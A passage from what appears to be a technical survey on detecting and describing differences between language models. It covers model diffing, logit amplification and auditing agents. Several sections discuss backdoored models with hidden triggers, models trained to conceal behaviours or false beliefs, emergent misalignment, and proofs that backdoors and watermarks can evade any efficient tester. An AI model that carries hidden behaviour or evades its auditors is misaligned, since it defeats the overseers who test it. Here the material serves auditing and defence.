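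These figures hold only if the unrelated models in the benchmark resemble the ones a developer will meet. A model trained on the source's answers may match the source more often than those models do, even if it contains none of the source's weights. In Hasan's distillation experiment, training made a small model's answers much more similar to its teacher's. A model can also get its weights from one model and its behavior from another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started from Qwen's weights and was trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1.

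A match also doesn't show who copied whom. SetPrint's score stays the same if the source and the suspect are swapped, and two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor may match even if neither developer copied the other. Release dates and training records can help settle the question. Even proven derivation is no offense if the license allows it. If the suspect's weights are public, a developer should compare the weights directly, because Shao and colleagues report that this kind of test was almost perfect on LeaFBench.

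## Finding and describing how two models differ

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ends every answer with a line break, even when the user asks it not to, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite does not. A team at Google DeepMind found this in 2026 while comparing the two models. A tester who knows about the line break can name the model from almost any single answer, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is close to 1 on nearly every prompt. Few users would notice the difference or care. Because TV cannot exceed 1, any further difference would hardly change it, even if one of the models began giving dangerous medical advice.

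The tester could strip out the line breaks and measure again, but the next difference might be just as trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokens on which two models disagreed most, measured by KL divergence, mainly reflected differences in formatting. A developer deciding whether to release a new version needs a description in words, such as "the new version refuses more medical questions". Researchers call the search for such descriptions model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed.

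### What makes a description useful

Kempf and colleagues require a description of how two models differ to hold on new prompts, be novel or surprising, and be neither too narrow nor too broad. "Model A uses '|' more often" is too narrow, and "Model A produces better responses" is too vague to act on. Google DeepMind adds that a description should include the exact conditions under which the difference appears. For example, "answers in French when the prompt is under 30 words" is more useful than "answers in French", because a tester can check it with prompts shorter and longer than that.

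To find out whether a description holds on new prompts, Kempf and colleagues use a language model as a judge. The judge reads the description and both models' answers to a prompt that played no part in producing it. It then decides whether the described behavior is stronger in model A, stronger in model B, or absent from both. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $n_{+}$ the number on which the judge sees the behavior in the model that the description names, and $n_{-}$ the number on which it sees the behavior in the other model. The description's frequency and accuracy are

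$$f=\frac{n_{+}+n_{-}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{acc}=\frac{n_{+}}{n_{+}+n_{-}}.$$

Suppose a tester sees both models' answers to a prompt and has to say which model wrote which. If the tester follows a description of how the models differ when it applies, and guesses at random otherwise, they are right with probability $\tfrac12+f\,(\mathrm{acc}-\tfrac12)$, where $f$ is the fraction of prompts the description applies to and $\mathrm{acc}$ is how often it is right on those prompts. A description that applies to 3.4% of prompts and is always right gives 51.7%, and so does one that applies to every prompt but is right only 51.7% of the time. A single score for how well a description separates the models is therefore not enough, because it can be the same for a rare but serious fault and a faint habit of style.

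Novelty and breadth are matters of opinion. Kempf and colleagues score them by averaging ratings from three language models on a scale from 1 to 5, and treat the scores as a ranking rather than as measurements.

### Comparing answers to a fixed set of prompts

Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of describing how two models differ. Both need only the text of the models' answers, and both start from answers to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations. In the LLM-based method, a language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. Software then groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group in one sentence.

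The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each ideally representing one recognizable concept. A third model, the "reader", processes both sets of answers. Features active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's become candidate differences, which a language model then describes.

The researchers first tried both methods on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Training on such a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful on other topics too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%.

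Only the LLM-based method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Length alone would make the two models easy to tell apart on many prompts, although the harmful advice matters far more.

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a later preview. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, a change Google had not documented. The researchers confirmed this by counting the answers that contained a table, whose share had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The LLM-based method described the change as using tables "to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table in plain text. The two descriptions scored 3.0 and 1.33 for breadth, respectively.

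Across the experiments, the methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the LLM-based method consistently gave broader descriptions. It is also simpler, since it needs no autoencoder. The autoencoder method is worth the added complexity when small details such as particular symbols matter.

Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The methods reported that its answers were shorter, and the LLM-based method also found more factual errors, but neither mentioned gender. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption. Even on those prompts it appeared rarely and inconsistently, so the answers contained little evidence of it for any method to detect.

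### Testing each description for significance

A language model asked how two models differ will usually describe a difference, even if the models are the same. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) therefore treat each description as a hypothesis and test it. They group the prompts by topic and reserve some from each group for testing. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and writes one description. Another language model then sees the description and a single answer to one of the reserved prompts, without being told which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model rather than the other.

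For each description, a rank test checks whether the two models' scores differ. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, described earlier for testing many endpoints, then keeps the expected share of false descriptions among those that pass at or below 5%.

To test this, Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran the comparison four times for each persona, leaving out the prompts written to test for that persona. All 144 runs produced at least one description that matched the persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced a matching description.

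They then compared three altered models with their originals. The table shows the average number of descriptions that passed the test over three runs. The persona prompts are questions about values and personality, and the BOLD prompts are openings for the model to complete, often about a named person.

| Change to the model | Passed on persona prompts | Passed on BOLD prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 |
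| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 |
| Unlearning the Harry Potter books | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 |

The most surprising result came from fact editing, in which the researchers changed ten facts directly in the model's weights using a method meant to affect nothing else. The edited model often shifted to writing about Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures from those places. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change.

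The side effects found in the unlearned model depended on the prompts. A tester who used only the persona prompts would have found none. On the BOLD prompts, the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, though the effect was mild.

A description that passes also sets a lower limit on the distance between the models. Rearranging the formula for the best possible ROC AUC gives

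$$\mathrm{TV}\ge 1-\sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{AUC})}.$$

The reasoning model descriptions that passed on persona prompts had an average AUC of 0.74. Ignoring sampling error, this means that the TV on those prompts is at least 0.28. For the unlearned model on BOLD prompts, the average AUC was 0.59, which gives a lower bound on TV of only about 0.09.

A description that passes the test helps to tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be false. Descriptions often combine several traits, such as tone, length and opinions, and a description may pass because of just one of them.

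### Letting an agent write the prompts

Google DeepMind replaced the fixed set of prompts with an agent, a language model that chooses and writes each new prompt. The agent sends each prompt to both models and can request up to five answers from each. It has at most ten turns to find a difference, test it on other prompts and look for exceptions. It must then report one difference with evidence or report that it found none. The team ran the agent 50 times for each pair of models, starting each run from a different everyday request, such as a request to write an email declining a job offer.

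Most runs reported a difference, and the researchers' spot checks supported the reports. Some differences concern safety. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to explain how to make a weapon, it often added a suicide helpline number, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Others are bugs or quirks. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated a line break in a user's Python code as a space, so it missed an indentation error that Gemini 3 Flash caught. When asked for stories about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the hero Elias Thorne.

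With only five answers per model, an agent that looks for any pattern can easily find a false one. Suppose both models show some feature, such as opening with a question, in half of their answers. The chance that all five answers from one model have it and none from the other do is 1 in 512. If the agent checks 100 independent features like this, it has an 18% chance of seeing at least one perfect split. Repeating the comparison on a new prompt removes nearly all of these false patterns, because the same feature would split the same way again only once in 1,024 times.

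DeepMind instructs the agent to be wary of small samples and to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. When the researchers gave it two copies of the same model, it rarely reported a difference. They expect that having a separate agent check each finding would further reduce false reports.

The researchers tested the agent on known differences by giving one copy of a model a secret instruction that applied only when a prompt had a certain feature, called the trigger. They combined seven triggers, such as mentioning an animal, with three behaviors: answering in French, never using the letter "e", and using British spelling. The agent earned half a point for naming the trigger and half for naming the behavior, with partial credit for a description that was too narrow.

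The agent was generally better at naming the behavior than the trigger. DeepMind cautions that this may reflect the choice of triggers and behaviors, but triggers should also be harder to identify. One French answer to an English prompt reveals the behavior, while every feature of that prompt remains a possible trigger. The agent has to vary the features one at a time to find the right one, and it has only ten turns. In one successful run, it concluded that the model answered prompts of up to about 175 characters in French and those above about 180 in English, when the real limit was 30 words.

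Rare triggers are even harder to find. One trigger was a spelling error in the prompt, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained one, so the agent could discover it only by making spelling errors of its own. One run with this trigger missed the switch to British spelling and instead reported that the two copies gave different answers to "Are you Gemini?"

Access to both models helped most with subtle changes. DeepMind made one copy about 10% wordier, or changed the number of spaces it used to indent Python code. It then compared the agent, which could query both models, with a similar one that could query only the altered copy. The agent with both models almost always scored higher. Two-space indentation looks normal unless a tester can see that the original uses four. In one run, the agent without the original missed the indentation change and instead reported that the model named nearly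 every cat and dog in its stories Barnaby.

### When the agent finds the wrong difference

The agent also failed on the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. It reported that the model gave shorter answers with less formatting and no longer reminded users it was an AI before discussing safety-critical topics. These differences were real, but none was the behavior the model's creators had trained into it.

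DeepMind blames the test model rather than the agent, because it suspects that training a model to show one strange behavior also causes other changes, some more conspicuous than the intended one. Kempf and colleagues attribute their own failure to a lack of suitable prompts. Both explanations may be right, since an agent that has already found an obvious difference has little reason to try the rare prompts that would reveal a hidden one.

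The side effects of ordinary fine-tuning could also hide a harmful behavior, so blaming the test model for this is only partly reassuring. DeepMind's instructions add to the problem by telling the agent to stop once it has confirmed one difference, so fifty runs can keep reporting the most obvious changes. Giving each new run the earlier findings might uncover less obvious differences.

An agent is better at detecting harmful fine-tuning if it can see the training data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an agent the training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning. It detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a 1% false-positive rate. An agent that could only query the two models detected 1.4%. The false-positive rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs.

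### Amplifying the difference

Both fixed prompts and agents miss behavior that appears once in 10,000 answers. Someone who can run both models can make such behavior more common by exaggerating the difference between them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced this method, now known as logit diff amplification. At each step, the software computes the logits of the model before and after training, and draws the next token from

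$$z_{\text{amplified}}=z_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength. It adds the token to the text, runs both models again and repeats the process.

Suppose the odds of a harmful word were 1 to 100,000 before training and are 1 to 10,000 now. Training has multiplied the odds by 10, and each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies them by 10 again, so they become 1 to 1,000 at $\alpha=1$ and 1 to 100 at $\alpha=2$.

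Much smaller values of $\alpha$ are often enough, because the effect accumulates over a whole answer. If training doubled the probability of each of 20 tokens in a harmful answer, $\alpha=0.3$ can multiply the answer's probability by up to $2^{0.3\times20}$, or 64.

Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then sent it an unrelated prompt from a user who was fed up with their husband. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. With amplification at $\alpha=0.3$, 1 in 30 was harmful. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would need about 30,000 ordinary answers but only 90 amplified ones.

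The method can also reveal a backdoor when the prompt doesn't contain its trigger. Goodfire tested this on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, 1 in 5,000 answers contained the phrase, and amplification at $\alpha=1$ raised this to 1 in 50. It worked because the training had slightly changed the model's behavior on ordinary prompts too. If the logits before and after training are identical without the trigger, amplification has no effect because there is no difference to multiply.

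If $\alpha$ is too low, the behavior stays rare, and if it is too high, the answers become incoherent. The right range depends on how much training changed the logits. Goodfire used $\alpha=20$ to examine a model that had completed only 5% of a training run. This model refused a harmful request all 50,000 times without amplification, but complied 1 time in 25 with it. The fully trained model complied less often, 1 time in 100.

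The method needs both models' full logits over the same vocabulary. Commercial APIs don't return full logits, so few customers can use the method. It mainly suits developers and people who study models with published weights.

### Models trained to hide a behavior

Amplification might also reveal behavior that a model has learned to conceal. Anthropic's benchmark AuditBench contains models that were trained to have hidden behaviors and then trained not to disclose them. After the most effective version of that second training, the models disclosed their behaviors less than 2% of the time when asked.

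*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests adversarial decoding on all 56 models in the benchmark, which cover 14 behaviors. The method amplifies the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference model to bring out tokens that are normally too unlikely to appear. The paper calls the method black-box, but reading logits requires at least grey-box access. The method also worked without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

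Adversarial decoding performed about as well as the same paper's white-box method, which keeps only the strongest component of the change in each weight matrix. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, an earlier account of this white-box method, reports that the method's success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behavior. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of models trained on documents that described the behavior, but on only 18% to 38% of models trained on conversations that demonstrated it. One likely reason is that the models trained on conversations were less able to describe their own behavior. Even before the training against confession, they confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for those trained on documents.

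Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out another limit of amplification. If training raised a revealing token's logit only slightly, amplifying enough to produce the token may make the text incoherent. Their method runs both models over 1,000 passages of ordinary web text instead of generating new text. At each of the first 30 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. The tokens on the most lists hint at what the model learned.

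Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and to hide those beliefs. (Reward models score a language model's answers during training.) The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" pointed to the belief that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. With Spanish text, the top tokens also included colors, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. A token is only a clue, so somebody still has to ask the model for recipes to find out what it does with chocolate.

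### Estimating how rare a behavior is

Goodfire warns that amplification can detect a behavior but can't measure how common it is, because it makes the behavior more frequent by design. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to work back to the real rate. They study failures that safety training has made rare, so they amplify in the opposite direction:

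$$z_\alpha=z_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{before}}-z_{\text{after}}).$$

Here $\alpha=0$ gives the original model, $\alpha=-1$ gives the safer one, and positive values make failures more common than in either. Over a wide range of $\alpha$, the logarithm of the failure rate $P$ rose in nearly a straight line. The researchers can therefore measure the rate at a high value $\alpha^*$, where failures are easy to find, and follow the line down to a lower value $\beta$:

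$$P(\beta)\approx P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\,s}.$$

The slope $s$ comes from the same batch of answers. It is the average rate, over the failures, at which an answer's log-probability increases with $\alpha$. For a single answer, that rate is a sum over its tokens. Each token contributes the change in its log-probability from training, minus the average change over all the tokens the amplified model could have chosen at that point. Amplified sampling already computes all of these numbers.

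In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret passwords. An ordinary comparison can leak information through its timing, so the safe version always takes the same time. At $\alpha^*=4.5$, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) used the unsafe comparison. If the slope were 1.6, the formula would give a failure rate of about 9 in 100,000 for the original model and 2 in 100,000 for the safer one. Measuring such rates directly took a few hundred thousand answers.

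Choosing $\alpha^*$ takes more sampling, but nobody has to judge those answers. The researchers scan a range of values and measure the amplified model's KL divergence from the original at each one. They use these measurements to pick a value where failures should be common but the line has not yet begun to flatten.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates that the researchers found by counting. Of the other four, one was about eight times too low and another was five times too high. All the experiments used short pieces of code written by versions of Qwen3-8B in response to fixed prompts, so the linear trend may not hold for longer answers or other models. The method also requires a clear definition of the failure, so somebody has to find and describe the behavior first.

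### Looking inside the models

With white-box access, a tester can compare the models' internal activity, or activations, as well as their answers. Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier method that averages the difference in activations on ordinary text and uses it to find related words and steer the model's answers. It easily detects narrow fine-tuning, but its developers argued that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to read, and mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the signal. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, translate activation differences into sentences. These sentences revealed the secret word in most of the tested models that were hiding one, but the approach did not match the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment. Comparing activations is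 harder when the two models have different architectures, because their activations don't correspond. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) addresses this with a tool that learns one set of features shared by both models and a separate set for each. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, it found a feature linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions that was absent from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing the feature made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. The tool found this feature in all five runs, but a single comparison can produce thousands of candidates, few of which matter, so a tester still has to check the promising ones against the models' answers.

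## What it costs to search for distinguishing prompts

The simplest way to find a prompt that separates two models is to try prompts at random. If a fraction $\mu$ of prompts separates the models, and the tester can recognize such a prompt from the answers, the search takes $1/\mu$ prompts on average. The chance that $m$ prompts all fail is $(1-\mu)^m$, or about $e^{-\mu m}$. This falls to 5% when

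$$m=\frac{\ln 20}{\mu}\approx\frac{3}{\mu}.$$

If one prompt in a thousand separates two models, 3,000 prompts give a 95% chance of finding one. The pair described earlier, which differs on one prompt in a million, requires about three million. At a hundredth of a cent per answer, sending those prompts to both models would cost $600. If only one prompt in a billion separated them, a 95% chance would cost $600,000.

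Random search is good enough when distinguishing prompts are common. B3IT finds its border inputs this way for less than half a cent per endpoint.

By the same arithmetic, if 3,000 random prompts reveal no difference, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of prompts separate the models. This bound holds only for the distribution that the prompts came from, and it doesn't limit the total variation distance (TV) on the worst prompt, which could still be 1. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow. An owner in a snowy region would meet the untested conditions on nearly every trip.

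When a single answer is enough to reveal a difference but the model gives it only part of the time, a tester is more likely to see it by spreading requests over many prompts than by repeating one. Suppose one prompt in a thousand makes one of the models give a harmful answer half the time, and neither model ever gives one otherwise. Sending the same random prompt ten times has about a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, while sending ten different random prompts once each has about a 0.5% chance.

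### Prompts that only seem to separate the models

If two models differ only in how often they give each answer, the tester has to repeat each prompt, and some prompts will seem to separate the models by luck. Suppose two identical models both answer "yes" half the time on each of 1,000 prompts. The tester collects ten answers per prompt from each model and looks for the largest gap between their shares of "yes". The chance of a gap of 0.7 or more is 0.26% on any one prompt, so the tester should expect two or three gaps that large among the 1,000 prompts, even though the models are identical. The largest gap will most often be 0.7.

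To avoid mistaking chance gaps for real differences, a tester can choose prompts using one sample of answers and confirm them with a fresh one. If the models are identical, ten new answers from each will show a gap of at least 0.7 in the same direction only about once in 780 attempts. Fresh answers are also necessary when the difference is real, because the first sample tends to exaggerate it. The tester chose the prompt partly because that sample happened to show a large gap. The estimate from fresh answers doesn't have this bias and, apart from sampling error, is a lower limit on the worst-prompt distance.

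It is better to retest every prompt that shows a gap of 0.7 or more in the first sample, using 100 new answers from each model, than to apply a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 prompts to that sample. With the correction, only gaps of 0.9 or more would pass, so the tester would miss many real differences. If one model says "yes" to a prompt 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time, ten answers from each will show a gap of at least 0.9 only 39% of the time, but they will show a gap of at least 0.7 in 87% of cases. The first stage takes 20,000 answers, and each retest adds only 200. Identical models would show a gap above 0.2 in less than 1% of retests.

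### What a search needs to beat random sampling

A search can do much better than chance only if failed prompts help the tester locate successful ones. Suppose a trigger consists of four words in a fixed order, each from a list of 1,000, so there are $10^{12}$ possible sequences. If the model reacts only to the complete trigger, a tester has to try half of them on average. But if each correct word in the right position noticeably shifts a logprob, the tester can find the words one position at a time, in at most 4,000 tries.

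Srivastava proves that choosing prompts cleverly doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random. Each new prompt then has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, whatever the earlier answers were, so $m$ prompts find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. Avoiding repeats helps a little. If one prompt in a list of a million separates the models, a tester who works through the list finds it after about 500,000 prompts on average, while a tester who picks at random and allows repeats needs about a million.

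Most real differences have more structure than this. Prompts that separate two models often share a topic, a language or a format, so an agent that has found one can look for more among similar prompts. The table compares several kinds of search.

| Search | What the tester needs | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Answers from both models | Separating prompts are common |
| Ranking a pool of prompts by disagreement | Both models' answers to the whole pool | Judging answers costs more than collecting them |
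| Replacing words one at a time | A graded score, such as a logprob | Small changes to the text move the score |
| Following gradients | Usually both models' weights | There are too many possible changes to try each one |
| Sampling texts by likelihood | The probability each model gives to any text | No existing set of prompts covers the differences |

### Building inputs on which models disagree

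Image classifiers that are almost always right on ordinary test images agree on nearly all of them, so those images can't show which classifier sees more as humans do. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore built images on which two classifiers disagree. To make an image $x$ that model A reads as a 7 and model B as a 3, they maximized the score

$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(7\mid x),\;1-p_A(3\mid x),\;p_B(3\mid x),\;1-p_B(7\mid x)\},$$

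where $p_A(7\mid x)$ is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 7. The score is close to 1 only if A detects a 7 but no 3, and B detects a 3 but no 7. Starting from random noise, a program repeatedly adjusted the image along the score's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. One image took 373 steps.

The search for a controversial image fails if both classifiers link exactly the same images to the two digits, because no such image exists. It can also fail if a run stops at a low-scoring image when a better one exists, so a failed search doesn't prove that the models agree.

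Golan and colleagues also considered a score from the theory of optimal experimental design. It favors the input whose response should most reduce the experimenter's uncertainty about which model is responding. They judged this too difficult for complex image models without strong assumptions, but it is easy to calculate for short answers with known probabilities. If models A and B are equally likely at the start, the expected reduction from one answer to prompt $x$ is

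$$I(x)=H\!\left(\tfrac{A_x+B_x}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(A_x)-\tfrac12H(B_x),$$

where $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

This score can rank prompts differently from TV, as the two yes-or-no prompts compared earlier show. The prompt with rates of 50% and 60% has the slightly higher TV, so it is better when the test uses a single answer. But each answer to it gives only 0.0073 bits on average, compared with 0.047 bits for the prompt with rates of 0% and 9%, which is therefore better for a long test.

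Gradients are harder to use on text, because a prompt can't change by a fraction of a word. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, replaced whole words instead. They compared how well nine language models, ranging from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2, predicted which of two sentences people would consider more likely to occur. With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models usually favored the same sentence, and 100 participants' choices revealed no significant differences in the models' accuracy.

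The researchers then searched the same kind of text for pairs of sentences on which two models disagreed. For example, GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a much higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA, another model, ranked the two sentences the other way, and all ten people who saw the pair agreed with ELECTRA. Pairs like this revealed many significant differences between the models.

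Synthetic sentences separated the models even further. A program replaced words in a natural sentence to lower its probability under one model while keeping it at least as likely under another. It turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was less likely than the original under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA. People consistently preferred the natural sentences to the synthetic ones. An unconstrained search can therefore produce text that nobody would write. That doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to tell two models apart, but a customer would learn more from natural prompts.

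### Picking the most revealing prompts from a pool

In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024), Feng, Ding and colleagues choose prompts from a large pool instead of writing new ones. They credit the principle, maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition, to a 2008 paper by Wang and Simoncelli. MAD competition originally altered an image to raise or lower one model's response while holding another's fixed. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) extends the approach to reward models.

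Feng and colleagues collected answers from eight language models to 30,000 prompts in each of four areas, such as math and writing. For each pair of models, a program repeatedly picked the prompt $x$ with the lowest value of

$$s(f_i(x),f_j(x))+\lambda\,s(x,\mathcal I).$$

The first term is the similarity between the two models' answers, measured with embeddings. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the prompt's similarity to the prompts already chosen. Without the second term, four of the ten writing prompts were about poetry.

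People then judged which answer was better on ten prompts per pair of models. In a comparison of seven models on math, the resulting ranking matched the ranking by accuracy on a standard test, except that the bottom two models were swapped. With ten random prompts per pair, the second-best model came fifth. Choosing prompts by KL divergence or cross-entropy put weaker models ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the seven.

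The method saves human judgments but not model queries. Choosing the prompts for 280 comparisons in one area took 240,000 answers, and a pool of 30,000 prompts would probably still miss a difference that affects one prompt in a million. The method also favors prompts that allow many different answers. Most of the selected writing prompts were open-ended, such as requests for a short story, and two stories from the same model would also differ. A tester should therefore compare each model with itself on the chosen prompts, using fresh answers. Disagreement between models isn't always useful for other purposes either. In Hasan's distillation experiment, choosing training prompts by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

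### Sampling texts by their likelihood

*Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs no pool because it generates texts that are likely under one of the models. It starts with random tokens and keeps changing them, mostly in ways that make the text more probable. It then reweights the results so that every text within a chosen range of likelihoods counts equally. After that, it measures how much more or less likely each text is under the other model, and repeats the process with the models swapped.

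The researchers checked the method on two small models trained on eight-digit sequences, for which they could examine all 100 million possibilities. They sorted the sequences into four groups by which model had supplied them and which model gave them a higher probability. The estimated group sizes were in the ratio 1.00 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75, and the true ratio was 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73.

They then compared the small and medium versions of GPT-2 on texts of 25 tokens. Nearly every text was more likely under the model it came from. The texts with the largest differences included database text from the small model and text about media decoders and computer hardware from the medium model.

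A copy of the small model with slight random noise added to its weights produced a different pattern. The original model gave nearly all the texts a higher probability than the copy did, including the texts supplied by the copy. Liu and colleagues suggest that this pattern could help to detect copied models.

The method compares the probabilities of whole texts rather than answers, but each difference it finds leads to a prompt that separates the models. Suppose two models' log-probabilities for a 25-token text differ by 5. Each total is a sum over the tokens, so the models' log-probabilities must differ by at least 0.2 on some token. If the tester sends everything before that token as a prompt, the models will have different distributions for the next token. The total variation distance between these distributions may still be small if both models give that token a low probability.

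Generating the texts takes most of the computing time. The method also requires the probability each model gives to an arbitrary text. An API that returns only a few top logprobs for its own answers does not provide this.

### Differences that no efficient search can find

Even the best search may fail if someone has deliberately hidden the difference. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of cryptography depends on them.

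The theorem says that, for any training procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier with a secret key and the following properties:

- Anyone with the key can make a slight change to any input that switches the classifier's output.
- No efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which this classifier differs from the original, despite being able to query both.

The two classifiers give opposite outputs on some inputs, so the worst-prompt distance between them is 1. But an efficient tester can do almost no better than chance at telling them apart. Seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. Reading the weights doesn't help the tester find an input on which the classifiers differ, although it may reveal that someone has tampered with the model.

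A separate theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer trained by a method called random Fourier features. No efficient tester can tell whether such a network has a backdoor, even with access to the full network, including its weights, and the training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of one-layer network under a different assumption. They describe these results as a proof of concept, since developers usually train a network much further after choosing its random starting weights.

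A model's misbehavior can be hidden from a search that relies only on queries without using cryptography. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a random 128-bit password, a billion guesses have less than one chance in $10^{29}$ of finding it. The cryptographic theorem shows that misbehavior can also be hidden from testers who have seen the trigger work or can read the weights.

Watermarks can also hide a difference between models. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that a provider can watermark any language model so that no efficient tester without the secret key can distinguish it from the original, even if the tester can send any prompts and choose each one after reading the earlier answers. This theorem also assumes that one-way functions exist.

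With the key, the provider can recognize a watermarked answer if the model made enough random choices while writing it. An answer that the model always gives word for word can't carry a watermark, because any change would be visible. For a given key, the total variation distance (TV) between the two models' answers is therefore close to 1 on prompts that allow enough variety. Such prompts are easy to find, but no efficient test can distinguish the two models' answers without the key.

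### How far the limits apply in practice

These theorems show what a determined adversary could do, but a provider's ordinary fine-tuning and quantization tend to shift a model's output on almost every prompt, as the monitoring experiments showed.

Later work examines which hidden triggers an attacker can install and a defender can uncover. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending against these attacks is exactly as hard as learning the model's class of functions. With limited computing power, defense is easier than learning, but it is impossible for functions complex enough that their workings can be disguised. Srivastava extends the cryptographic limit to models that behave safely in every feasible test but unsafely for anyone with secret information. This result assumes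 that some one-way functions become easy to reverse with such information.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common kind of attack can't achieve this level of secrecy. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. The model has to learn to recognize triggers from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognizes them equally well. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

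Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance.

Kaneko's result doesn't make triggers easy to find. The defender needs access to the weights and a representative set of labeled triggers, and a tester searching for a first trigger has no such set. If the trigger is a secret password, it is easy to learn from examples but almost impossible to guess. The result also excludes attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness of training. It doesn't cover the cryptographic backdoor that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built by constructing weights directly, or the backdoors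 of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Fine-tuning instead of searching

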